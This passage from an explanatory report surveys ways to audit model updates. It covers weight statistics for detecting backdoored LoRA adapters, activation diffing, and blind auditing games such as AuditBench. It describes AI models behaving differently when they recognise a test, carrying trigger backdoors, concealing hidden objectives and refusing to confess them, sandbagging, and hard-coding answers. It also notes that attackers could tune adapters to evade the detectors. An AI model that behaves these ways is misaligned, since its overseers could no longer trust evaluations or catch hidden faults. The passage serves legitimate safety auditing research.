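A before-and-after comparison is most misleading when the update changes how often the model recognises a test. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and misbehaves at rate u otherwise, including in real use. If it recognises a share r of the test prompts, its measured failure rate is (1 − r)u. With r at 20 percent and u at 10 percent, the old model fails 8 percent of the tests. If the update raises r to 80 percent and u to 20 percent, the new model fails only 4 percent, even though its failure rate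 in real use has doubled.

The numbers are invented, but recognition can change that much during training. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test rose from 20 to 80 percent over its training. Kaplan cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. He also describes a model that had learned to cheat during training and became misaligned more broadly. After further safety training on chat prompts, it looked fine in chat tests but still misbehaved as an agent. This can happen even if the model doesn't recognise the test, because the test prompts may resemble the training prompts too closely.

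Some of the evidence is encouraging. Kaplan had two language models rate how much each of his prompts looked like a test, and he found no less drift on the prompts that looked most like tests than on the others. He also cites a 2026 study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. His models were small, and he doesn't claim to have ruled the problem out.

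A model is less likely to recognise that it is being tested when the prompts come from real users. Google DeepMind used 50,000 anonymised user prompts to compare its partly and fully trained Gemini models. An auditor using real prompts should also include the system prompts and memories that the product would add. Real prompts don't come with correct answers, so grading is less reliable, and Google DeepMind warns that many of the problems its graders flagged were probably false alarms. Grading errors matter less when comparing two models, because errors that affect both equally tend to cancel.

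## What can be read from the changed weights?

An auditor who inspects only the weights doesn't run the model, so the model can't detect a test and the auditor doesn't have to guess which prompt would reveal a change. The weights also contain everything that training changed. Simple statistics can sometimes show that an adapter is unusual, but predicting from the weights what the adapted model will do has proved much harder.

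### Measuring a weight change

For a LoRA adapter, the change in a weight matrix is ΔW = BA. For a model fine-tuned without an adapter, the auditor gets ΔW by subtracting the old matrix from the new one. Auditors usually measure the size of ΔW by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

If a rank-one adapter has B = (3, 4) as a column and A = (1, 0) as a row, their product BA has the rows (3, 0) and (4, 0), so its Frobenius norm is √(9 + 16) = 5.

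The singular value decomposition splits any such matrix into simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how much of the incoming activation lies along an input direction v, multiplies that amount by the singular value σ, and adds the result to the output along a direction u. All directions have length 1, and the singular values are ordered from largest to smallest. The example has only one part, with σ₁ = 5, v₁ = (1, 0) and u₁ = (0.6, 0.8).

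The Frobenius norm also equals √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …), so each squared singular value is the amount of the change's "energy" (the squared norm) in one direction. The first direction's share is σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …), which is 100 percent in the example. A ΔW with singular values 4 and 3 also has norm 5, but only 16/25, or 64 percent, of its energy is in the first direction, so an auditor can't distinguish the two changes by their norms alone.

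These statistics should come from the product BA, because the separate factors aren't unique. If we double B to (6, 8) and halve A to (0.5, 0), the norm of B rises from 5 to 10 and the norm of A falls from 1 to 0.5, but ΔW stays the same, and so does the model. An auditor who compared the B matrices of two adapters could therefore find a large difference that has no effect on the model.

### Two detectors of poisoned adapters

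Developers share LoRA adapters through public sites such as Hugging Face, and anyone can upload one with a backdoor. The operators of a site that hosts hundreds of thousands of adapters can't easily run them all, and wouldn't know which triggers to try. In 2026, two groups published detectors that use only the weights.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, start from the idea that a backdoor is a simple rule linking a trigger to a response, so it should concentrate the weight change in few directions. They examine one layer and the four matrices of its attention mechanism, the part of a model that draws on earlier tokens. For each matrix they compute five numbers from ΔW:

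- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the Frobenius norm
- the concentration E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …), which resembles the energy share but without the squares
- the entropy H = −Σ πᵢ log πᵢ, where πᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of all the singular values
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high if a few entries are far larger than the rest

For the rank-one example, E is 1 and H is 0. For singular values 4 and 3, E is 0.57 and H is 0.68. Four matrices give each adapter 20 numbers, which a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) uses to classify the adapter as clean or poisoned.

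One experiment used 600 rank-16 adapters for each of three small open models (Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B). For each model, 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters were used to fit a classifier and set its threshold, and 50 of each kind were used to test it. The poisoned adapters respond to either a rare token or an ordinary-looking phrase, and the share of poisoned training examples varies. All three classifiers labelled every test adapter correctly.

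The two measures of size, σ₁ and the Frobenius norm, contributed least. Used alone and averaged over the four matrices, they gave AUROC scores between 0.57 and 0.65, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The best measure of shape was concentration for Qwen (0.83), entropy for Gemma (0.82) and kurtosis for Llama (0.98).

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, summarizes an adapter's weight changes in a single number. The number is the standard deviation of the changed matrices' Frobenius norms, after each norm is adjusted for the matrix's dimensions. Suppose four matrices have adjusted norms of 2, 2, 2 and 2 in one adapter and 1, 1, 1 and 5 in another. Both average 2, but the standard deviations are 0 and 1.7. The higher value suggests that training concentrated on one part of the model.

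Lelle's adapters turn Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a security filter that labels prompts as attacks or harmless. The poisoned adapters contain a backdoor that makes the filter label an attack as harmless when the trigger is present, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stays around 95 percent. On 34 adapters, the standard deviation separated clean from poisoned perfectly (AUROC 1.000).

### What the perfect scores leave open

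A detector can score perfectly by learning something that happens to accompany the poisoning, such as a different dataset or a longer training run. Lelle guards against this fairly well by keeping all 546 clean training examples, adding the poisoned ones to them, and capping every run at 200 steps. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use the same mix of adapters for all three base models, but their table of this mix lists datasets only for the clean adapters. For the poisoned ones, it gives the attack type and poisoning rate. If the clean and poisoned adapters also differed in their ordinary training data, the classifier could have learned that difference instead.

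The test set differs from the calibration set in its random seeds, which determine details such as the adapter's starting values. Its datasets and two attack types were already used in calibration. The abstract mentions code and classification tasks among the test adapters, but the table lists only instruction following, mathematics and question answering for the test set. The result therefore shows that the detector works on new training runs with familiar datasets and attack types. A harder test would leave an entire dataset or attack type out of calibration.

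Even for familiar adapters, 50 clean test cases are too few to show that false alarms are very rare. With zero errors in 50, the true rate could still be as high as 5.8 percent, at 95 percent confidence. On a site with 100,000 clean adapters, that rate would mean 5,800 false alarms.

Lelle did try his statistic on other adapters, and the results are the most useful part of his paper for an auditor. The perfect score on the 34 adapters isn't a held-out result, because he used the same adapters to calibrate the detector. When he moved to the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, the AUROC fell to 0.65, and no similar statistic exceeded 0.70. The random seed now affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did. (The comparison had only four clean adapters, so the 0.65 is itself imprecise.)

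On Llama 3.2 1B, the standard deviation scored 0.56, while several other statistics, including the average norm, scored 1.000. These perfect scores are weak evidence that the statistics detect poisoning, because they rest on six adapters. A statistic unrelated to poisoning would have at least a 1 in 20 chance of separating six adapters perfectly in the expected direction, and Lelle examined several statistics, which made a perfect score by chance more likely.

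Changing the rank caused a different problem. At ranks 8 and 32, the standard deviation was still higher for every poisoned adapter than for any clean one. But the threshold set at rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. Lelle points out that the rank is listed in the adapter's configuration file, so an auditor can set a separate threshold for each rank. This is harder to do for a learning rate or training method that the uploader doesn't disclose.

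Neither detector has been tested against an attacker who knows about it. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't adapt, and they cite earlier work that made backdoors harder to spot in the weights. Lelle's threat model allows the attacker to alter the whole training procedure, but his attack changes only the training data. An attacker could compute the published statistics and keep training an adapter until it looked ordinary.

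Lelle considers a behavioural test more portable than the weight statistic. The test adds candidate phrases to prompts and flags those that change the adapter's answers suspiciously often. Thresholds set on the 1.5B model also worked on the 7B model and on Llama. But when none of the phrases resembled the trigger, the test missed 13 to 17 percent of the poisoned adapters. Among the original 34, the weight statistic caught every poisoned adapter that the behavioural test missed. Using both makes sense where the weight statistic has been calibrated on comparable adapters.

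### Why size doesn't measure the change in behaviour

In the rank-one example, the update adds (3, 4) to the output when the activation entering the matrix is (1, 0), but adds nothing when the activation is (0, 100). The norm of 5 limits how much the update can add for an activation of a given length, but the actual effect depends on whether the model's activations point along v₁. A backdoor can exploit this by using a direction that activations point along only when the trigger is present. Later layers can then amplify the effect or be unaffected by it.

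In November 2026, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, showed how few weights need to change. Their method, Deletion Tuning, can only set weights to zero. It works on the gate matrices, which control how strongly each neuron (an intermediate value inside a layer) contributes to the layer's output. Each gate weight gets a trainable score G, and during training the model uses

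w × 1 / (1 + exp(−αG))

in place of the weight w. The number α rises as training proceeds, which pushes the multiplier towards 0 or 1. At the end, weights with a negative score become zero and all the others keep their original values.

They trained Llama 3 8B by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems of which the original model solved 60.3 percent.

| Method | What training can change | Accuracy | File size |
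| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | 83.2% | 30,633 MB |
| LoRA, rank 1 | A rank-one addition to each of seven matrices per layer | 83.4% | 10.0 MB |
| Random sparse tuning | 0.05% of weights, chosen at random | 83.1% | 26.6 MB |
| Deletion Tuning | Gate weights, by setting them to zero | 83.6% | 8.4 MB |

Deletion Tuning removed fewer than 0.05 percent of the model's weights. It matched full fine-tuning on models with up to 30 billion parameters, and did the same with two other kinds of training in the largest models tested. It fell short on smaller models, reaching 54.4 percent against 60.5 percent on Llama 3.2 1B.

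Which weights are deleted matters far more than how many. Lu and colleagues also deleted weights without any training, using a standard pruning rule that removes those that appear least important. They tried deleting eight different fractions of the weights, from half down to 1 in 8,192. Even the best of these left each model within 2.4 percentage points of its original accuracy.

An auditor therefore can't judge how much a model has changed from the number of changed weights or from equal benchmark scores. On GSM8K prompts, the KL divergence from the original Llama 3 8B reached 1.5 for the fully fine-tuned model but stayed at or below 0.05 for the model trained with Deletion Tuning, although the two solved about the same share of problems. Random sparse tuning changed about as many weights as Deletion Tuning but moved the model's outputs much further and damaged its performance on older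 tasks more. Lu and colleagues conclude that deletion itself, rather than the small number of edits, limits the side effects.

Their measurements also show a risk in using singular values to detect backdoors. The stable rank, (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁², is the inverse of the first direction's share of the energy. After the same harmless mathematics training, it was 1 to 2 for LoRA, 66 to 93 for Deletion Tuning and 410 to 650 for random sparse tuning. The first direction therefore held at least half the energy with LoRA and about 0.2% with random sparse tuning. A high concentration can come from the training method as easily as from a backdoor, so an auditor has to compare an adapter with clean ones made in the same way.

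A small edit can also raise a benchmark score sharply for a reason that isn't visible in the score. Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT had GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, repair the small open model Qwen3.5-0.8B. According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report, Astra changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016 percent, and the model's score on the mathematics test MATH-500 rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. The model had been repeating itself until it ran out of space, and the edit reduced the share of answers cut off this way from 93 to 33 percent without teaching it mathematics. A similar attempt on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely gets stuck in loops, raised its score only from 6.8 to 7.7 percent.

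*A Bias in Disguise* (2026) compares Astra's edit with another edit aimed at the same loops. The alternative changes 4,096 weights in the first three layers (140 in its smallest version) and adds nearly the same vector whatever the input. Astra's edit is in layers 15 and 19 and adds a vector that depends on the input. The two aren't equivalent, because Astra's edit rarely ended the loops when answers had shorter length limits. Still, an auditor who had learned to recognise one of these repairs in the weights would not recognise the other.

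The location of the largest change is also only a rough guide to which weights produce the new behavior. In Lelle's poisoned adapters, the gate matrices grew most. He tested which matrices the backdoor depended on by overwriting their activations in the middle and later layers, one type of matrix at a time. Overwriting the gate matrices' activations cut the response to the trigger from 73 to 10 percent, while overwriting those of the "down" matrices, which turn the neurons' values back into the layer's output, cut it to 3 percent.

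### Watching the largest directions

Singular directions can be more informative when the auditor combines them with activations. Each input direction v of ΔW is a pattern that the update responds to, so an auditor can measure how closely the new model's activations line up with the most important directions. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) proposes monitoring the cosine similarity between the fine-tuned model's activations and the top singular vectors of ΔW. An unusually high or low value indicates that the input activates something that fine-tuning added.

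In the rank-one example, an activation of (0, 100) has a similarity of 0 with v₁ and an activation of (2, 0) has a similarity of 1, so the monitor would flag only the second. The direction comes from the weights, so the auditor can choose it without examples of the trigger. This is an advantage over a dictionary trained on activations, which can't learn a pattern that its training text never produces. But the monitor warns the auditor only when somebody uses the trigger. It is therefore better suited to watching a model in use than to approving it beforehand, unless the auditor can find texts that activate the direction and identify what they have in common.

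To interpret the output side, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues take the top singular direction of one attention matrix, convert it into scores for vocabulary tokens, and check whether the word their backdoor produces is among the top 20. An auditor who didn't know the word would have to pick it out of the list. The list is most likely to help when the backdoor produces one fixed word, because a tendency such as giving bad financial advice doesn't correspond to a single token.

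The method relies on the important change being among the largest. If an update teaches a model a lot of mathematics and one rare bad habit, the top directions may all concern mathematics.

### Comparing neurons one by one

An auditor can make a more detailed comparison by looking at individual neurons. Fine-tuning normally keeps their order, so neuron 500 in layer 10 of the new model is the updated version of neuron 500 in layer 10 of the old one. The auditor can compare the two neurons' incoming weights, or the texts on which each is most active, without training a dictionary. If most neurons had a clear meaning, a list of the ones that changed most would partly describe the update.

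Researchers disagree about whether most neurons have a single meaning. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that they do. In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron) have one main job, and about 7 percent have two related ones. In his own 2023 project at OpenAI, only about 2 percent of neurons were judged readable, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of his examples still seem to mix concepts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *I Can See Everything* that the 2 and 90 percent figures measure different things, so they don't show that the share of readable neurons rose by that much.

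Even if every neuron were perfectly readable, the comparison could miss a change that is spread thinly. In Deletion Tuning, for example, Lu and colleagues' figures imply about three million deletions in Llama 3 8B, which has 458,752 neurons with 4,096 gate weights each. If the deletions were spread evenly, each neuron would lose only six to eight gate weights. Its old and new gate weights would have a cosine similarity of about 0.999, so every neuron would look almost unchanged, even though the model went from solving 60 percent of the problems to 84 percent. Lu and colleagues suggest comparing the weights deleted for different tasks, but they haven't yet tried to interpret the deletions.

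### Models that describe weights

Ideally, an auditor would get a plain-language description of what changed. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025), Goel and colleagues train a model to describe its own weight change. They fine-tune many copies of a model in known ways, then use these copies to train an adapter that makes a modified copy answer questions about how it was modified. When they attached the adapter to copies not used in its training, those copies accurately described their hidden behaviours in one setting and newly learned facts in another. The researchers had created both kinds of change, so it remains unclear how well the method would describe a kind that its training examples didn't include. The method also requires running the model, and the auditor has to trust the answer or check it by other means.

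Takehi and colleagues instead gave the raw numbers to a separate model, Astra, and reported in a blog post of 2 November 2026 that it could tell what small networks had been trained to do. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), one of two replication papers that month, reports that in the original work Astra named, without tools, the video game that each of four networks played. It also identified the training language of three small text models from their middle layers alone. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, said in the Hindustan Times article *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* that Astra could probably do this only because its training had included earlier human experiments of the same kind.

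In the other replication, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute in London found that Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in 12 of 12 attempts (*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*). Both models' accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights, so the models were getting the answer from the weights.

Most of what could be read from the weights came from the first layer. The networks take a 10 × 10 grid as input, with separate channels for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. Weights for cells that are never occupied in training keep their small initial values, so a heatmap of the first layer shows where each kind of object appeared, and a person can see the paddle or the maze in it.

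Goworek and colleagues therefore trained networks on three games that were not part of the original experiment. In one, moles appear in nine holes, and the player hits a mole by walking to it and choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra identified the three-by-three layout and named the game every time, but incorrectly inferred that the player catches moles by stepping on them. In another game, an asteroid must dodge shots from a spaceship, and Astra never detected that the ship was firing. Astra located the objects but mostly failed to identify what the actions did, which is what an auditor needs to know.

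Networks are easier to read when a model has set their weights directly instead of training them. Astra wrote a network that plays the game Breakout, in which only 815 of the 20,486 weights aren't zero. Astra and Opus 5.5 each translated this network into a short program by analysing its weights in Python, without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. So weights can yield a complete description if they implement a few explicit rules, but training spreads a model's behaviour over nearly all of its weights.

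Goworek and colleagues then tried an actual audit. They gave Astra the weights, as plain text, of two language models with 190 million parameters each, told it that one was poisoned, and asked which. Astra could read and write files but not run code. The poisoned model writes gibberish when its input contains a trigger.

| What Astra had to pick out | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 |
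| Model poisoned by extra training at the end | 7 of 10 |
| Adapter with a malicious persona, paired with a harmless one | 23 of 32 |
| Adapter with a backdoor, paired with a harmless one | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two levels of reasoning effort |

Random guessing would get half of these right. It would get at least 7 of 10 about 17 percent of the time, so the second result is weak evidence. It would get at least 23 of 32 only about 1 percent of the time, but those 32 attempts involve two malicious and two harmless adapters, which form only four different pairs. That result may show that Astra could tell these particular adapters apart, not that it can tell malicious adapters from harmless ones in general. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, got 23 of 28 right on the easiest task and did no better than chance on the persona adapters.

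Astra never identified a trigger or described the malicious behaviour in any audit, including all 64 attempts on backdoored adapters. Even when it was right, its explanations were unreliable. For the model poisoned throughout training, it noticed that a few rarely used tokens had clearly been trained in one model and not in the other, and concluded that they were the trigger. Those tokens more likely came from the gibberish, which the researchers had drawn from the whole vocabulary. For the model poisoned at the end, Astra mostly concluded, wrongly, that training had taught the model to stop writing early.

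The ban on running code made the task harder than a real audit needs to be. The model poisoned at the end was the clean model plus a little extra training, so subtracting one set of weights from the other would have isolated the change. Astra had both sets but no practical way to subtract them, and could rarely tell which model came later. Goworek and colleagues expect better results with programming tools, and mention recent reports of comparable audits that used Python. Their study took three days, and they haven't tested that expectation.

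## How well do these methods find a change the auditor does not know about?

Goworek and colleagues told Astra that one of the two models was poisoned, but an auditor reviewing a real update isn't told whether it changed anything that matters. Many of the other results so far come from researchers who knew what they had planted when they judged whether a method had found it, an advantage that a blind test removes.

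### The blind test

One group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and keeps the details secret. An auditor, either a team of people or an AI agent, gets the model, some tools and limited time or queries, and writes down what the training did. A grader with the true description scores the answer. The scores depend heavily on how many guesses the auditor gets and how close a guess has to be to count as correct.

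Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes what seems to be the first such test on a language model. Reward models score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 flaws that reward models might have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented all 52 as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited flaws outside those 47, so it had apparently learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. The researchers then trained it not to admit this aim.

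Four teams investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. After an open-ended period, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams had a sample of the training data, found the small part of it that described the flaws, and succeeded. The fourth team had no access to the data and failed.

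The best team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and found the documents by looking through the SAE latents that the sentence activated. Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text with a similar meaning worked equally well. But when the starting text was a recipe with misplaced chocolate, the search returned only other recipes, while the active SAE latents included some about flaws in reward models.

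Access to the data therefore mattered more than the choice of tool, although Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams and one model. A real fault may not come from a small set of documents. The tactics Anthropic describes don't include comparing the model with its earlier version, so the game tested auditing in general rather than diffing.

Later games varied the task. In one on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, the auditors had to separate two sandbagging models from three harmless ones. According to *Diff Mining*, they classified only one of the five correctly. In the game described in *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, one team trains two similar networks, only one of them on data with a hidden harmful behaviour, and the other team has to compare the two and identify the compromised one.

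Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues point out in *AuditBench* (2026) that people can't audit the same model blind again once they know what was changed. Researchers can restart an AI agent with no memory of earlier audits as often as they like, so the larger blind tests use agents as auditors.

### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested a much simpler tool than a crosscoder. It needs no trained dictionary. The auditor runs the models from before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and records the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens. For each position j, the auditor then computes the average difference:

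δ_j = (1/N) Σ [h_ft,j(x_i) − h_base,j(x_i)]

If fine-tuning changes the activation by (2, 1) on one text and by (−2, 1) on another, the average change is (0, 1). Averaging leaves the part of the change that is common to all the texts, because the parts that vary tend to cancel. The texts are unrelated to the fine-tuning, so a large average difference means the update affects the model even where it shouldn't.

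Two methods translate the vector δ_j into words. The logit lens applies the model's last step, which normally turns activations into logits, to δ_j and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Patchscope puts a scaled copy of δ_j into a prompt that gets the model to repeat a word, and records which word comes out. Patchscope worked better. At the most informative position, between 20 and 80 percent of its top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model and the kind of training. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the relevant tokens included "Culinary".

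The auditor can also steer the fine-tuned model with δ_j as it answers ordinary requests. An automatic search picks the largest multiple of δ_j that still gives coherent text. When steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained to love cats offered a coffee for cats, and a model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks.

Minder, Slocum and colleagues tested this on 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had been trained on invented documents to learn false facts, six gave harmful advice, six played a game with a secret word, and one expressed a love of cats. The auditor was an agent based on GPT-5. It received the tokens and the steered answers, and could then send a few prompts to both the original and fine-tuned models. A grader model scored the agent's description of the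 change from 1 to 5. The researchers ran each setup five times.

| Agent | Prompts sent to both models | Broad objective found (score of 2 or more) | Details found (score of 4 or more) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without the lens | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The comparison was fair to the agent without the lens, which could also question both models, had ten times as many prompts, and saw normal answers to the same 20 requests that the researchers used for steering. The lens clearly gave the other agent information that questioning didn't.

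The 91 percent figure still overstates how well the agent did. For a model with false facts, an agent could score 2 by naming the topic, such as baking advice. Only higher scores required specific claims, such as the oven temperature. An auditor who learns only that an update concerned baking still has to find out what is wrong. The 20 false-fact models also came from only five sets of facts, each taught to four models, so they are less varied than 20 models with different facts would be.

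### The trouble with narrow model organisms

The paper's most important result casts doubt on its own test models. Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspected that the trace was a kind of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its training error by favouring cakes whatever the input.

To test this, they ran the fine-tuned model but replaced the part of its activation along δ_j with the corresponding part from the original model. This made the model worse at predicting its fine-tuning documents, so the constant shift had been helping it predict them. Two of the three models they tested became better at predicting ordinary text. The third, Gemma 3 1B, did not, because its activations had shifted so much that replacing any part of them did damage.

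Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about each false fact and added up to 80,000 pieces of web text. Adding only 4,000 pieces reduced the trace a lot. With 40,000 pieces added, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. With 80,000, steering produced text hardly closer to the fine-tuning data than ordinary answers were.

Some of that drop occurred because the mixed-in text also made the models learn the false facts less well. This effect was pronounced in Llama 3.2 1B. It was much smaller in the other two models, so there the lens failed to detect facts that the models had learned.

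The researchers also tried the lens on ordinary chat tuning, where it revealed little or nothing. It revealed more in models adapted to a specialised domain, but less than in narrowly trained models. When the researchers compared a narrowly trained chat model with the *base* model, so that the difference also included all of the chat training, the agent did about as well as before because the effects of the narrow training dominated the difference.

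A commercial update mixes many kinds of data and looks more like the diluted models than the narrow ones, so the 91 percent is a poor guide to how well the lens would work on one. The Delta-Crosscoder's results have the same limitation, because its ten test models were of the same narrow kinds. Minder, Slocum and colleagues recommend that anyone who makes model organisms mix in as much unrelated data as they can without losing the implanted behaviour.

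*Diff Mining*, whose authors include three from the lens study, tests a method on these harder models. For each token v in the vocabulary it takes the change in logit,

Δ(v) = ℓ_ft(v) − ℓ_base(v)

at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each of those 30,000 positions it marks the 100 tokens that rose most, and then it ranks all tokens by how often they received a mark. A token can rank high even if the model would almost never write it, which the lens's single average vector may not show.

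The method found more relevant tokens than the lens at every level of dilution, from fine-tuning data alone to a mix with twice as much ordinary text. Agents that saw the method's tokens also scored higher at every level. This is one of the few direct comparisons of two diffing methods in which the auditor does not know what changed.

A second result, on an open copy of the model with the 52 reward-model beliefs, is less blind because the researchers had the list of beliefs. The top tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. They included "Kotlin" (one belief concerns that programming language), "chocolate" and the names of several chemical elements. On multilingual text, they included colour words, which match a belief about Spanish answers. Somebody who sees "aluminum" without the list is unlikely to guess that the model believes reward models give higher scores to answers with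 atomic numbers in brackets.

### AuditBench

AuditBench is a larger set of test models with more variety in how they learned their behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally.

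The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from transcripts of 3,000 conversations that show the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. The others learned from 40,000 invented documents that describe PRISM-4 as having the behaviour. Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to confess. The milder training had the model imitate evasive answers. The stronger one, KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), also penalised confessions. There are 56 models in total, one for each combination of the 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two ways of hiding them.

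Sheshadri and colleagues reported in March 2026 that models trained on documents confessed on about 51 percent of test prompts, and models trained on transcripts on about 9 percent. After the models were trained with KTO not to confess, the rates fell to about 2 percent and 1 percent.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one more tool. It made ten guesses at the end, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. Each configuration ran 16 times on each model.

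| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate over all 56 models |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target model continues raw text without a chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's answer. In the scaffolded versions, a second model writes many varied prompts for the technique and gives all the results to the agent. Petri is a separate auditing agent that holds long conversations with the target.

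The tools that use the model's internals did worse than the scaffolded ones. On the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned from documents and had only the milder training against confession, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On the KTO models, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

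The agent's success depended as much on how the researchers had trained the models as on which tool it used. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of audits of the easiest type of model and 22.2 percent of audits of the hardest, which was trained with both transcripts and KTO. On the hardest type, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. With scaffolded text completion, the agent succeeded in over 80 percent of audits of each of the two types trained on documents, so a benchmark with only those types would have made the problem look nearly solved.

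The scoring makes the auditor look better in two ways. The agent gets ten guesses and can succeed even if nine are wrong, but a developer would have to check each wrong guess. Every target also has an implanted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would flag a harmless update.

The agent did not have the original Llama for comparison in any of the 13 configurations. The 58 percent score therefore comes from examining a single model, and a useful diffing method should score higher.

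### Evidence that the agent doesn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked, without using an agent, whether a tool's output contained enough evidence to identify the behaviour. Some tools did well on this check but didn't help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

One problem is that the agent doesn't use the tool enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. The agent with the plain version succeeded in only about 15 percent of runs on document-trained behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably brought out.

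A tool can also distract the agent. A model steered toward honesty often admits to faults it doesn't have, and the agent then follows the false lead. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and in half of these runs they used their questions to test ideas from Petri.

Auditors can fail to form the right hypothesis even when they have good evidence. One model hard-codes the expected answers to impossible programming problems and presents the result as a solution. Some of its active SAE latents were about the input and output formats of programming contests, which is close to the behaviour, but agents still asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

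The evidence was sometimes enough for the agent to find the change. One of the document-trained models expresses scepticism about AI regulation when specific laws come up. The agent detected this in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat and in 8 when it was shown SAE latents about AI governance. With scaffolded text completion it succeeded in 15, so detecting the change didn't require access to the model's internals.

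A more capable agent might use the same tools better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow. Until then, it is not enough for a method to include the right token or latent somewhere in its output, because the auditor must also recognise that it is relevant. This affects many of the results in earlier sections, where the researchers themselves recognised the relevant latent.

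*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to test for a behaviour the auditor already suspects, but not a way to find out which behaviour to suspect. The auditor trains between 3 and 25 percent of the model's parameters on the suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour learns it in fewer steps than one that has never shown it. This difference disappears if the auditor trains too many parameters.

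### Two diffing methods on AuditBench

In 2026, researchers tested two methods on AuditBench that do use the earlier model. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* introduces SVD rank truncation. For each matrix, it keeps only the first part of the weight change's singular value decomposition:

W' = W + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ

The auditor then questions the model with these truncated weights instead of the suspect model.

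AuditBench models have learned a behaviour and have also learned to hide it. The idea rests on a guess that training puts the behaviour and the hiding into separate parts, and that the behaviour's part is larger. The post calls this guess speculative, because nothing forces training to separate the two. Suppose that in one matrix the behaviour has singular value 5 and the hiding has singular value 2. Truncation keeps the 5 and deletes the 2, so the model still has the behaviour but no longer hides it. The stable rank in this example is (25 + 4)/25 = 1.16, and most matrices in the AuditBench adapter that the post examines have a stable rank between 1 and 2.

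They used 15 prompts to ask each truncated model to confess to something unusual, then gave the answers to GPT-5, which made ten guesses. They repeated the whole experiment nine times.

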